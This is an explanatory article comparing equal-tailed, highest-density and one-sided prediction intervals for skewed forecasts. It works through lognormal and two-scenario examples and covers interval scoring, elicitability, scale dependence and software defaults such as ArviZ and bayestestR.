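# Equal-tailed, highest-density and one-sided intervals for skewed forecasts

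## How one forecast yields several different ranges

A prediction interval is a range that should contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability. Forecasters of energy demand, retail sales and epidemics routinely issue such ranges because a single number does not show how far off it might be. Many start with a forecast distribution, the full set of probabilities that a model or person gives to the possible values of the unknown quantity, and publish a range as a summary of it. The stated probability does not determine the range's endpoints, because a continuous distribution contains infinitely many intervals that each hold exactly 80 percent of the probability. The usual rules for choosing one can give upper ends that are a decade or more apart.

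A prediction interval is a range for a future outcome. Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for when certain AI capabilities will arrive, which runs from 2027 to after 2050. A confidence interval, by the convention that Chatfield (1998) follows in *Prediction Intervals*, is a range for a quantity that is fixed but unknown. For example, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a confidence interval for the length of task that a given model completes half the time.

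### Density, quantiles and central values

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has an even chance of happening within eight years, and that a wait of several decades is quite possible. A lognormal distribution suits this belief. It gives no probability to values below zero, and the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, so a range around the median is found by dividing and multiplying the median by the same factor. With a median of 8 years and a log standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of the probability lies between 8 ÷ 2.72 and 8 × 2.72 years, or 2.9 and 21.7 years.

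Density is probability per unit of the scale, here per year. In the example, the density at 8 years is 5.0 percent per year, so the six months around that point hold about 2.5 percent of the probability. At 28.8 years, the density is 0.6 percent per year. Because density depends on the unit, changing the scale (from years to the logarithm of years, for example) changes the heights of the curve and can move its peak.

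Adding up the density from the left gives the cumulative probability F(t), the probability that the quantity is at or below t. In the example F(8) is 50 percent: the event has an even chance of having happened by year 8. Quantiles come from reading the same curve in the other direction. The quantile Q(p) is the value with a share p of the probability below it, so Q(0.10) is the 10th percentile. For the example,

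Q(p) = 8 × exp(z),

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p to its left. That point is −1.28 for the 10th percentile and +1.28 for the 90th, which gives 2.2 and 28.8 years.

The headline number for a forecast could be its median, mode or mean. The median, Q(0.50), has half the probability on each side and is 8 years by construction. The mode is the value with the highest density. For a lognormal with log standard deviation σ, it equals the median times exp(−σ²), here 8 × exp(−1), or 2.9 years. The mean is the probability-weighted average and equals the median times exp(σ²/2), here 8 × exp(0.5), or 13.2 years. Only 16 percent of the probability lies below the mode and 69 percent lies below the mean, because a small chance of a very long wait raises the mean without moving the mode.

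The choice of range tends to influence which central value is reported with it. In *Probable Points and Credible Intervals, Part 1*, a guide to summarising distributions, Bååth (2014) pairs the mode with the highest-density interval and the median with the interval between two quantiles, and warns that the mean can be far from the centre of the density when a distribution is skewed and has a fat tail. Bååth adds that these pairings are not required. A forecaster can report a median with a highest-density interval, but the reader then needs to know that the two come from different rules.

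### Equal-tailed, one-sided and highest-density ranges

The coverage level, c, is the probability that an interval is said to contain. De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Mean-Tilted Intervals*, give a compact way to see all the candidates at once. Every unbroken interval with coverage c runs

from Q(u) to Q(u + c),

where u is the share of probability that falls below the interval and can take any value from 0 to 1 − c. Picture a window of fixed probability sliding along the distribution. Its width in years changes as it slides, but its coverage does not, and the kinds of range differ only in where they stop it.

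The equal-tailed interval stops the window in the middle, with the same probability below as above. Its ends are

Q((1 − c)/2) and Q((1 + c)/2).

The 80 percent equal-tailed interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which is 2.2 to 28.8 years in the example. The 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile (z = ∓1.645), or 1.5 to 41.4 years. An equal-tailed interval always contains the median but can exclude the mode, as the example's 50 percent interval of 4.1 to 15.7 years does.

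A one-sided interval leaves all the excluded probability in one tail. The upper bound at level c is Q(c), so under this forecast the event has a 90 percent chance of happening within 28.8 years and an 80 percent chance of happening within 18.6. The lower bound is Q(1 − c), so the event has a 90 percent chance of taking longer than 2.2 years. The ends of the 80 percent equal-tailed interval, 2.2 and 28.8 years, are therefore also the 90 percent one-sided bounds.

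Every value inside a highest-density interval has a higher density than any value outside it. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, describes the interval by lowering a horizontal line from the peak of the density curve. The line crosses the curve at two points, which become the ends of the interval once the area under the curve between them reaches the coverage level. If the curve has one peak, the interval is unbroken and contains the mode, as *Highest Posterior Density Intervals of Unimodal Distributions* (2024) notes. It is also the shortest interval at its coverage level. If the curve has several peaks, the line can cross it more than twice, and the highest-density region, which need not be a single interval, can consist of separate pieces.

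No general formula gives the ends of a highest-density interval directly, so software searches for them. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), a machine-learning paper, picks a lower end, uses the quantile function to find the upper end that completes the coverage, compares the densities at the two ends, and adjusts the lower end until they match. For 80 percent coverage, a natural starting point is the equal-tailed interval, which runs from 2.2 to 28.8 years and has densities of 7.9 percent per year at the lower end and 0.6 percent at the upper. Moving the lower end down until only 1 percent of the probability lies below it gives an interval of 0.8 to 19.2 years, with densities of 3.4 and 1.4 percent. The densities match at 1.5 percent per year when the interval runs from 0.46 to 18.7 years.

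The lognormal happens to allow a check by hand. Write z for the logarithm of t/8. Up to a constant factor the density per year is then

exp(−z²/2) × exp(−z),

and completing the square turns this into exp(−(z + 1)²/2), again up to a constant. That expression is symmetric about z = −1, which is the mode. Two dates therefore have equal density exactly when one is the mode multiplied by some factor and the other is the mode divided by the same factor. Coverage of 80 percent requires a factor of 6.36, and 2.94 years divided and multiplied by 6.36 gives 0.46 and 18.7. For 90 percent the factor is 9.82 and the ends are 0.3 and 28.9 years.

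| Range | Coverage | From (years) | To (years) | Width | Probability below | Probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 80% | 2.2 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 10% | 10% |
| Highest-density | 80% | 0.5 | 18.7 | 18.2 | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| One-sided upper bound | 80% | 0 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0% | 20% |
| Equal-tailed | 90% | 1.5 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 5% | 5% |
| Highest-density | 90% | 0.3 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 0.05% | 9.95% |
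| One-sided upper bound | 90% | 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 0% | 10% |

The 80 percent highest-density interval is almost a third shorter than the equal-tailed one because it splits the remaining 20 percent very unevenly, with about 0.2 percent below the interval and 19.8 percent above it. A reader who assumes that an 80 percent range leaves a one-in-ten chance of a later date would underestimate that chance by a factor of about two. The interval is close to a one-sided bound, except that it also leaves out a small range of the earliest dates.

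Because the forecast is skewed, two intervals with different coverage can nearly coincide. The 90 percent highest-density interval ends at 28.9 years, almost exactly where the 80 percent equal-tailed interval ends, since each leaves about 10 percent of the probability above it. The two also begin less than two years apart. A forecaster could therefore correctly publish nearly the same pair of dates as an "80 percent range" or a "90 percent range", so readers can't interpret the percentage without knowing which rule produced the range.

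### Why skew drives the ranges apart

When a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the equal-tailed and shortest intervals are both unique and identical (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020, *Scoring Interval Forecasts*). Equal tails on a symmetric curve put the two ends at the same distance from the centre. The density is therefore the same at both ends, and with a single peak, this makes the interval the shortest as well.

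When a forecast is skewed, an interval that leaves equal probability in each tail need not have equal density at its two ends. Probability is concentrated in a few years on the short side of the peak and spread over many on the long side. In the example, a year just below the equal-tailed interval's lower end holds more than ten times as much probability as a year near its upper end. Dropping years from the upper end and adding fewer at the lower end can therefore shorten the interval while keeping the same coverage, until the densities at the two ends are equal. This also removes an oddity of the equal-tailed interval, which leaves out year 2 (density 7.6 percent per year) but includes year 28 (0.6 percent). Whether that is a defect depends on what the range is for.

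How much the intervals differ depends on how skewed the distribution is. The 80 percent ranges below come from distributions that all have a median of 8 years and differ only in their log standard deviation. Skewness here means the standard measure of asymmetry, which is zero for a symmetric curve.

| Log standard deviation | Skewness | Equal-tailed (years) | Highest-density (years) | Highest-density: below / above |
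|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 5.8 to 11.0 | 5.4 to 10.5 | 5.8% / 14.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 4.2 to 15.2 | 3.0 to 12.8 | 2.6% / 17.4% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 2.2 to 28.8 | 0.5 to 18.7 | 0.2% / 19.8% |

The upper ends of the ranges differ by about half a year at the narrowest setting, where few readers would care which rule the forecaster used, and by ten years at the widest. Wide uncertainty about a positive quantity usually comes with skew, so the choice of rule matters most in the forecasts where readers most need the range.

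De Leon and colleagues measure the same effect across several families of distribution by comparing the mean of the values inside an 80 percent interval with the mean of the whole distribution, in standard deviations. For a normal distribution the difference is zero under either rule. For a gamma distribution with skewness 1, another common model of positive quantities, the values inside the equal-tailed interval average 0.09 standard deviations below the overall mean, and those inside the shortest interval average 0.27 below. Both shifts grow roughly in proportion to skewness, and the shift for the shortest interval is about three times that for the equal-tailed interval. But a beta distribution, which is confined between 0 and 1, with a skewness of only 0.6 has a shift of 0.28 for its shortest interval, so skewness alone does not predict how much the choice of rule will matter.

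They also describe a rule that removes this shift. Their mean-preserving interval stops the sliding window where the values inside have the same mean as the whole distribution. The 80 percent interval for the lognormal example runs from 3.1 to 55.6 years, with 17.4 percent of the probability below it and 2.6 percent above. Forecasters rarely publish this interval, but it shows that the highest-density interval is one choice among many. With the same skew, favouring the mode moves the range towards the present, while preserving the mean extends it decades further out.

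When the density is highest at zero and falls from there, the highest-density interval becomes a one-sided bound. Brehmer and Gneiting use this case to show that the kinds of interval generally differ, since the shortest interval runs from 0 to Q(c) while the equal-tailed interval starts above zero. If an event has the same chance of happening at every moment, its waiting time follows an exponential distribution, which has this shape. With a median wait of 8 years, the 80 percent highest-density interval is 0 to 18.6 years and the equal-tailed interval is 1.2 to 26.6 years.

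When statisticians estimate a parameter from data, the difference between the two intervals often shrinks as the sample grows. *Predictive discrepancy of credible intervals for the parameter of the Rayleigh distribution* reports that they tend to converge in this way for one such estimate. In a forecast of a single waiting time, the difference remains however much data there is. Even a forecaster who knew the constant chance in the exponential example exactly would have to choose between an upper end of 18.6 years and one of 26.6.

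## The case for equal-tailed intervals

Both ends of an equal-tailed interval are quantiles, so a reader can use one without the other and convert either to a different scale. Graders can also score the interval with a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the interval they believe. In many settings, no such rule exists for the highest-density interval.

### Reading and converting the ends

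Each end of an 80 percent equal-tailed interval is also a 90 percent one-sided bound. In the lognormal example, a reader who worries only about an early arrival can therefore use the 2.2 years and ignore the 28.8. The ends of the highest-density interval, 0.5 and 18.7 years, are the 0.2nd and 80.2nd percentiles, but a reader couldn't work out those percentiles from the interval alone.

Equal-tailed ranges at different coverage levels also give points on the same cumulative curve. The 80 percent range, the 50 percent range (4.1 to 15.7 years) and the median (8 years) give a reader five points, from which they can sketch the rest. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of epidemic forecasts, requested quantiles at preset levels. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that quantiles at levels symmetric about 50 percent are equivalent to a family of equal-tailed intervals.

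As the coverage level falls towards zero, the equal-tailed interval shrinks to the median and the shortest interval shrinks to the mode, as Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) observe in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. A forecaster who reports a median with an equal-tailed interval is therefore using the same rule for both. The median can also be scored with absolute error, a simple measure that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true median, whereas for broad classes of continuous distributions no score does the same for the mode.

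Quantiles also survive a change of scale. If T is the waiting time and g is any strictly increasing function, then

P(g(T) ≤ g(Q(p))) = P(T ≤ Q(p)) = p,

so g(Q(p)) is the p-quantile of g(T). A forecaster can work in log years or calendar dates and convert the ends afterwards. bayestestR's *Equal-Tailed Interval (ETI)*, a manual page for a package in the statistics language R, gives the example of moving from log odds to probabilities. A decreasing conversion, such as from a waiting time to a rate per year, only swaps the two ends.

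Highest-density intervals do not carry over from one scale to another. In log years the lognormal forecast is symmetric, so its 80 percent highest-density interval is the same as its equal-tailed interval. Converted back, that interval runs from 2.2 to 28.8 years, which differs from the highest-density interval calculated in years. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could both use highest-density intervals and publish upper ends ten years apart because one worked in years and the other in log years. *Trading Bias for Precision* (Rice, Lumley and Szpiro, 2008) finds the same weakness in the interval that extends a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the mean. Of the three kinds of interval it compares, only the one whose ends are quantiles carries over.

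A range with unequal tails, such as the 5th to the 85th percentile, converts just as cleanly if the forecaster names the percentiles. The advantage of equal tails is that the coverage level fixes both percentiles, so a headline needs only one percentage.

### The interval score

The usual way to grade an interval forecast is the interval score, or Winkler score, after the statistician who studied it in 1972. For an interval from a to b with coverage c, let α = 1 − c be the probability left outside. If the outcome is y, the score is

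(b − a)

+ (2/α)(a − y) if y is below a

+ (2/α)(y − b) if y is above b.

Lower scores are better. At 80 percent coverage, 2/α is 10, so the score is one point for each year of the interval's width plus ten for each year by which the outcome misses it. If the event in the example happens in year 10, the equal-tailed interval scores 26.6 and the highest-density interval scores 18.2. If it happens in year 40, the equal-tailed interval scores 138 and the highest-density interval scores 231.

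To see which interval gives the lowest expected score, start with the lower end. Raising a by a small amount saves that much width, but if the outcome falls below a it also adds 2/α times that amount to the charge. The expected score therefore changes, per year of movement, by

−1 + (2/α) × F(a).

Raising a lowers the expected score as long as F(a) is below α/2, so the best a has exactly α/2 of the probability below it. At the upper end, an extra year of width adds one point but removes 2/α points whenever the outcome lies beyond b, so extending the interval lowers the expected score until α/2 of the probability lies above b. The best interval therefore runs from Q(α/2) to Q(1 − α/2), which is the equal-tailed interval. Neither end depends on the other or on the height of the density. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) expresses this algebraically by writing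 the interval score as a sum of two quantile scores, one for each end.

For the lognormal example, the expected scores at 80 percent coverage break down as follows, with each figure rounded separately.

| Range | Width | Expected charge for early outcomes | Expected charge for late outcomes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, 2.2 to 28.8 years | 26.6 | 0.7 | 22.5 | 49.8 |
| Highest-density, 0.5 to 18.7 years | 18.2 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 55.1 |

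The highest-density interval saves about eight points of width and loses about fourteen on late outcomes. It would still look like the better forecast on most single occasions, because it gets the lower score whenever the event happens within about 19.5 years, which has a probability of 81 percent. But its advantage is usually eight points, and when the event takes longer than 28.8 years it scores 93 points worse. Its overall disadvantage shows only in an average over many forecasts.

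Large forecasting competitions in energy and retail sales have used versions of this score to pick winners, and *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that forecast financial returns, applies it to their 80 percent intervals. Other scores also have this pair of quantiles as their best report. For example, applying any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to a, b and y before scoring leaves the best report unchanged. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the Winkler score is the only such score, apart from changes that don't affect rankings, under two conditions. The score must be symmetric, so that a mirror-image forecast and outcome get the same result. It must also either stay the same when the origin shifts (such as counting years from 2026 instead of 2000) or be differentiable and change in proportion to the unit, so that moving from years to months multiplies every score by 12.

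There can be good reason to give up those conditions when a forecast is skewed. If misses are measured in years, a few very late outcomes can dominate the average score, and if the forecast has an infinite mean, the expected score is infinite wherever the interval ends. Measuring misses on a log scale reduces the influence of late outcomes. On that scale, the example's equal-tailed interval has an expected score of 3.5, compared with 4.8 for the highest-density interval computed in years, so the equal-tailed dates still score better when misses are weighted differently.

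Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, scored language models this way on questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with each answer recorded as a power of ten. The models' 99 percent intervals contained the true answer only about 65 percent of the time. Adjusting the intervals using errors on a separate set of questions lowered the average score by 59 percent. The adjusted intervals had a larger penalty for width and a much smaller one for misses.

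### Why the shortest interval has no such score

The equal-tailed interval naturally wins under a score whose optimum is the equal-tailed interval, an objection that Askanazi and colleagues illustrate with an example. The outcome follows a beta distribution between 0 and 1, with its peak at zero and a long right tail. One forecaster reports the shortest interval with 75 percent coverage, which is 0.13 wide. Another aims for the equal-tailed interval but misplaces both ends, and reports an interval that is 0.19 wide and covers only 70 percent. The second interval is wider and has less coverage, yet its expected score is better, at 0.26 against 0.29. The first forecaster leaves all the excluded probability in the long tail, where misses are large, and the score penalises larger misses more. The first forecaster could fairly complain if the organiser had asked only for a short interval with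 75 percent coverage.

Setting different penalties for early and late misses would make the highest-density interval optimal only in special cases. With a penalty of λ₁ per year for early misses and λ₂ for late ones, the best interval to report runs from the quantile at 1/λ₁ to the quantile at 1 − 1/λ₂. For the lognormal example, the highest-density interval would be optimal with penalties of about 457 and 5. For the narrower forecast, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the penalties would need to be about 38 and 6, so the organiser would have to know the shape of the forecast before deciding how to score it.

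Rice and colleagues consider a different loss, equal to the size of the reported set plus a fixed penalty k for any miss, however near or far. The set that minimizes the expected loss contains every value with density above 1/k, which makes it a highest-density region. But its coverage depends on the forecast as well as on k. In the lognormal example, a penalty equivalent to 67 years of width gives 80 percent coverage, and the same penalty applied to the narrower forecast gives 93 percent. A forecaster facing this loss therefore has no reason to report an 80 percent region in particular.

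Statisticians call a summary elicitable if some scoring rule makes the truthful report the best report in expectation. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable, by the argument above, but Brehmer and Gneiting show that the shortest interval is not, for several broad classes of distribution. One of their examples, taken from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, uses only rectangles.

Two hypothetical models forecast when an event will happen. Model A spreads 80 percent of the probability evenly over the first year, puts none in the second year, and spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly from the end of year two to the end of year five. Model B spreads 80 percent evenly over the first two years and the remaining 20 percent as in model A. The shortest 80 percent interval is 0 to 1 years under A and 0 to 2 years under B.

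If a forecaster gives model B a weight w and model A the rest, the first year has probability 0.8 − 0.4w, which is below 80 percent for any positive w. The first two years together still hold exactly 80 percent, and starting the interval later would replace higher-density years with lower-density ones. So the shortest 80 percent interval is 0 to 2 years for every positive w, however small.

Suppose some score did make the shortest interval the uniquely best report. Let D be the expected score of reporting 0 to 1 minus the expected score of reporting 0 to 2. Under model A alone, D must be negative, because 0 to 1 is the right answer and lower scores are better. Under model B alone it must be positive. Expected scores average in proportion to the weights, so for the mixture

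D(w) = (1 − w) × D(A) + w × D(B).

D rises linearly with w from a negative value to a positive one, so it is still negative when w is small. But 0 to 2 is the right answer for every positive w, which requires D to be positive there too. No score can satisfy both conditions, because the right answer jumps from one year to two as soon as w is above zero, while an average of scores changes continuously with w.

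The general theorem in the same paper does not require rectangular distributions, which are artificial. It applies to any class that contains a distribution with zero density in stretches on both sides of its shortest interval, along with shifted and rescaled copies of that distribution and their mixtures. A separate result covers whole-number outcomes. Because the proof relies on the empty stretches, it does not apply to classes in which every value has positive density. Brehmer and Gneiting leave that case open, including mixtures of normal distributions, which forecasters often use. The lognormal has positive density at every positive value, so their theorem does not rule out a score for shortest intervals among smooth forecasts like it. Nobody had found such a score when they wrote. Askanazi and colleagues suggest that, under strong assumptions about shape, a referee might infer the whole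 distribution from the interval's two ends and score that.

Some distributions have several shortest intervals of equal length, so an organiser could ask for any one of them or for all of them. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the shortest interval is not elicitable under either request. Asking only for "an 80 percent interval" has a similar problem. Brehmer and Gneiting find that no score makes the intervals with the right coverage, and only those, the best reports. An organiser who wants honest ranges therefore has to say which quantiles to report.

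People who want the range where the probability is most concentrated have an elicitable alternative. The organiser can fix the length and ask for the interval most likely to contain the outcome, instead of fixing the coverage and minimising the length. Brehmer and Gneiting call this the modal interval, and it is scored only as a hit or a miss. In the lognormal example, the best ten-year interval runs from 0.8 to 10.8 years and holds 61 percent of the probability. It is also the highest-density interval at that coverage. The forecaster has to state the 61 percent separately, and that figure does not affect the hit-or-miss score.

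Citing the same difficulties, Askanazi and colleagues argue more radically that forecasters should give up on intervals and instead publish and compare whole distributions. Brehmer and Gneiting agree that full distributions are the gold standard. But when a headline has room for only two dates, the objection to intervals applies far more to ranges with unstated quantiles than to equal-tailed ones.

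### Events that have not happened yet

Forecasts of waiting times raise a further problem, because they may have to be scored before the event happens. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) address this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, whose flood model runs seven days ahead, often without the river reaching the flood threshold. They prove that intervals whose endpoints are quantiles remain elicitable when outcomes are observed only up to a fixed cut-off. The modified score replaces any forecast or observed date beyond the cut-off with the cut-off itself.

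Suppose the cut-off in the lognormal example is year 20 and the event has not happened. The referee can score both intervals without knowing when it will happen. The equal-tailed interval becomes 2.2 to 20 and the outcome becomes 20, so the score is the interval's width, 17.8. The highest-density interval ended at 18.7, so its score is 18.2 for width plus 12.9 for the miss, which totals 31.2 before the parts are rounded.

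The mean depends on how far the tail stretches past year 20, and outcomes recorded only as "after year 20" carry no information about that. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score based on such outcomes can elicit the mean. For a forecast that extends decades ahead, this favours a median with an equal-tailed range over a mean with any range.

### Whether an interval answers a decision

The statistician Andrew Gelman says on the forum for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, that no decision has a 90 percent interval as its answer. In his view, someone making a decision should average the value of each option over the whole distribution. He regards intervals as summaries that help people understand a distribution, much as graphs do, so the right kind depends on what the author wants to communicate.

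In a 1972 paper, Winkler took the opposite approach. According to Rice and colleagues, Winkler treated the two ends of the interval as an underestimate and an overestimate of the unknown quantity, attached a loss to each, and derived the interval with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a port must book a berth for a ship with an uncertain arrival date, and pays a daily rate from the first day of the booking to the last. If the ship arrives before the booking starts, each day of waiting costs 20 times the daily rate, and if it arrives after the booking ends, each extra day of berth costs the same. The port's total cost, in units of the daily rate, is the Winkler score with α = 0.1. The cheapest booking on average runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the arrival date, which is the 90 percent equal-tailed interval.

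Taken literally, then, Gelman's remark is wrong, but it still holds as a warning about published ranges, because the port's costs determined the percentiles. If early days cost 50 times the daily rate and late days five times, the cheapest booking would run from the 2nd to the 80th percentile, with unequal tails and 78 percent coverage. A forecaster who writes for many readers can't choose one range that suits all their costs. An equal-tailed range at least gives them two points on the cumulative curve, and a reader with other costs can ask for other percentiles of the same forecast.

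### Software defaults

Many analysts use their software's default interval rather than choosing one themselves. bayestestR's *Confidence/Credible/Compatibility Interval (CI)* page lists a 95 percent equal-tailed interval as the default. A drawback, according to the package's manual, is that such an interval can leave out some of the more probable values, as it does when the distribution peaks at the edge of the scale.

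ArviZ, a Python package for examining Bayesian models, had about 75 million downloads by the time Martin, Abril-Pla and colleagues (2026) described its redesign in *ArviZ*. Before version 1.0, its default was a 94 percent highest-density interval. The default is now an 89 percent equal-tailed interval, according to the ArviZ migration guide. The developers say that 89 percent gives more stable summaries than 94, and that seeing an unusual number reminds users that the level is a choice.

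For a normal curve, the new default interval is 15 percent narrower than the old one. The effects of the two changes on width almost cancel in the lognormal example, where the old default gives 0.2 to 37.9 years and the new one gives 1.6 to 39.6 years. An analyst who upgraded could easily miss that the probability of an outcome before the range had risen from about 0.02 percent to 5.5 percent.

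## The case for highest-density intervals

An equal-tailed interval can leave out years that are ten times as probable as some it keeps, which a highest-density interval never does. The highest-density interval also includes a peak at the edge of the range, which an equal-tailed interval cuts off. However, these advantages depend on the scale on which the forecaster measures density, and a highest-density interval is harder to compute from simulated draws than from a formula.

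### Density, length and peaks at a boundary

George Box and George Tiao recommended highest-density intervals in a 1973 textbook. Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, say that these intervals were standard before analysts worked from simulations. They suspect that much of the present preference for equal tails comes from convenience, since percentiles are easier to read off thousands of simulated values than the shortest interval is.

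Another textbook treatment, O'Reilly's *2.6 Highest density regions*, begins with a geologist who wants to know whether some rocks are less than 400 million years old, and who can compute that probability without an interval. When no particular limit matters, the book describes two aims as sensible: an interval with higher density inside than outside, and an interval that is as short as possible. If the distribution has one peak, the same interval meets both aims.

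The highest-density interval is the right choice for some decisions. Suppose an agency wants an 80 percent chance of having a response team on duty when an event happens, and each year of duty costs the same. The cheapest schedule covers the years with the highest probability density. In the lognormal example, with its median of 8 years, the agency would pay for 18.2 years of duty, compared with 26.6 if it covered the equal-tailed interval. The agency needs only to have a team on duty when the event happens, whereas the port's costs in the previous section rose with each extra day by which the ship missed its booking.

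The psychologist John Kruschke prefers highest-density intervals for judging whether a distribution rules out a value, such as zero effect. On the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, he compares two distributions. In the first, 2.0 percent of the probability lies below zero, so the 95 percent equal-tailed interval excludes zero. But the density at zero is high enough to put it well inside the highest-density interval. In the second, 3.0 percent lies below zero, so the equal-tailed interval includes zero even though the density there is low. Kruschke thinks it would be wrong to reject zero in the first case. He finds the highest-density rule more useful and intuitive, though he does not call the equal-tailed rule incorrect. Critics dispute his use of density as a measure of how credible a value is.

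The case is more persuasive when a distribution peaks at a boundary. Liu and colleagues use Donald Rubin's analysis of experiments at eight schools, which estimated how much a treatment's effect varied from school to school. The variation is measured by a standard deviation, which cannot be negative. Its distribution peaks at zero, which would mean the treatment works equally well at every school. The shortest 95 percent interval starts at zero, but the equal-tailed interval must leave 2.5 percent of the probability below its lower end, so it starts above zero whatever the data show. A reader could conclude that the experiments had ruled out equal effects, when zero was excluded only because of the choice of interval.

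The practical difference can still be small. When Gelman and Bob Carpenter reanalysed a survey of how many people had caught the coronavirus, they reported a 95 percent shortest interval of 0 to 1.8 percent. The original researchers had given 1.1 to 2.0 percent. A commenter on Gelman's *Shortest posterior intervals* (2020) guessed that an equal-tailed interval would have been about 0.1 to 1.9 percent. If so, nearly all of the change came from the reanalysis rather than the kind of interval. But a lower end of 0.1 percent could suggest definite evidence of infections, which a lower end of zero would not.

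The Bank of England used highest-density bands for one of the best-known published forecasts, its fan chart of inflation. Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998) explain in *The Inflation Report projections* that the Bank started at the mode and moved two points outwards, keeping their densities equal, until the band between them held 10 percent of the probability. It shaded that band darkest and added paler pairs of bands, 10 percent at a time, up to 90 percent. They acknowledge that the median and mean can fall outside the darkest band when the risks are heavily skewed. In the lognormal example, that band would run from 2.4 to 3.6 years, and the median of 8 years would fall in the fifth-darkest shade. In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, Wallis (1999) objected that policymakers defined monetary stability in terms of average inflation over a number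 of years, which the mode understated. Centring a forecast on the mode makes sense under an "all-or-nothing" loss, where every miss is equally bad however large, but Wallis considered that unrealistic for inflation. Wallis proposed a fan chart built from equal-tailed intervals, which better showed how far the risks lay above the inflation target.

### Forecasts with two peaks

In *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* (1995), the statistician Rob Hyndman recommended highest-density regions for forecasts that are skewed or have several peaks. A year later, in a paper quoted by the software company SAS (2016), Hyndman called them "often the most appropriate subset" for summarising a distribution. One of Hyndman's examples, shown again in R-bloggers' *Visualization of probabilistic forecasts* (2014), is a forecast of a laboratory blowfly population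 from a model that uses different equations above and below a threshold. After the first ten steps, the forecast has two peaks, and the 50 percent region splits into two pieces.

Forecasts of dates can take the same shape when they combine two scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to an early scenario, a normal distribution centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and 40 percent to a late one, centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 4 years. Dates here are in decimal years, so 2028.5 is the middle of 2028. The 80 percent equal-tailed interval runs from the 10th percentile, 2028.5, to the 90th, 2052.7, a length of just over 24 years. It includes 2036.0, where the density is about 0.01 percent per year, but leaves out 2028.0, where the density is 6.6 percent per year.

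The edges of the highest-density region are what O'Neill (2022) calls level sets of the density, so the density is the same at all of them. Let z₁ be the distance from 2030 to the edge of the first piece, in units of 1.5 years, and z₂ the distance from 2050 to the edge of the second, in units of 4 years. The peaks are far enough apart to treat separately. Their heights stand in the ratio of 0.6/1.5 to 0.4/4, or four to one, so the density at the two edges is equal when

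z₁² − z₂² = 2 ln 4 = 2.77.

The pieces must also hold 80 percent of the probability between them. The values z₁ = 1.86 and z₂ = 0.83 meet both conditions. The early piece holds 56 percent and runs from 2027.2 to 2032.8, and the late piece holds 24 percent and runs from 2046.7 to 2053.3.

| 80 percent range | Dates | Total length (years) | Probability left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed interval | 2028.5 to 2052.7 | 24.1 | 10% before, 10% after |
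| Shortest single interval | 2027.5 to 2050.7 | 23.2 | 2.8% before, 17.2% after |
| Highest-density region | 2027.2 to 2032.8 and 2046.7 to 2053.3 | 12.2 | 1.9% before, 10% between, 8.1% after |

The region is half as long as the equal-tailed interval, and it shows that the forecaster considers the late 2030s unlikely. The agency with the response team could stand it down for nearly 14 years and still have an 80 percent chance of being ready. The median and mean show little of this pattern. The median is 2031.5, inside the early scenario, and the mean is 2038, where the density is about 0.04 percent per year.

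A single unbroken interval loses almost all of this advantage. To hold 80 percent of the probability, it has to include part of both scenarios and everything between them, so the shortest one is less than a year shorter than the equal-tailed interval. It is also not a true highest-density interval, because it includes 2036 but leaves out 2052, which has a higher density (3.5 percent per year). Software that returns a highest-density interval as two numbers may be reporting this range. Bååth (Publishable Stuff, 2014) says that a mode with one interval obviously does not work well for an example distribution with two peaks.

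Even a region that can split may leave out the second scenario when the coverage level is low. In this forecast the 50 percent region is a single piece, from 2027.9 to 2032.1, because the densest years all belong to the early scenario. The late scenario appears only at coverage levels above 54 percent. A reader who saw only the 50 percent region would not know that the forecaster gave a 40 percent chance to an event around 2050.

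### Dependence on scale

Forecasters build highest-density intervals by ranking values by density, and the ranking can change with the scale. When a forecaster converts from years to another scale, the new density at each point is the density per year multiplied by the Jacobian, which is the number of years per unit of the new scale at that point. On a natural-log scale, one unit is a factor of about 2.72 in waiting time, and the Jacobian is the waiting time in years.

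This is why the lognormal example's equal-tailed interval is also its highest-density interval in log years. At both ends, the density per year multiplied by the waiting time is 17.5 percent per log unit. Using the rate per year, which is one divided by the waiting time, shifts the highest-density interval later still.

| Scale used to compute the 80 percent highest-density interval | Peak, converted to years | Interval, converted to years | Probability below / above |
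|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2.9 | 0.5 to 18.7 | 0.2% / 19.8% |
| Log years | 8.0 | 2.2 to 28.8 | 10% / 10% |
| Rate per year | 21.7 | 3.4 to 138 | 19.8% / 0.2% |

All three rows describe the same beliefs, but the upper end varies by a factor of seven and the supposedly most probable waiting time varies by about as much.

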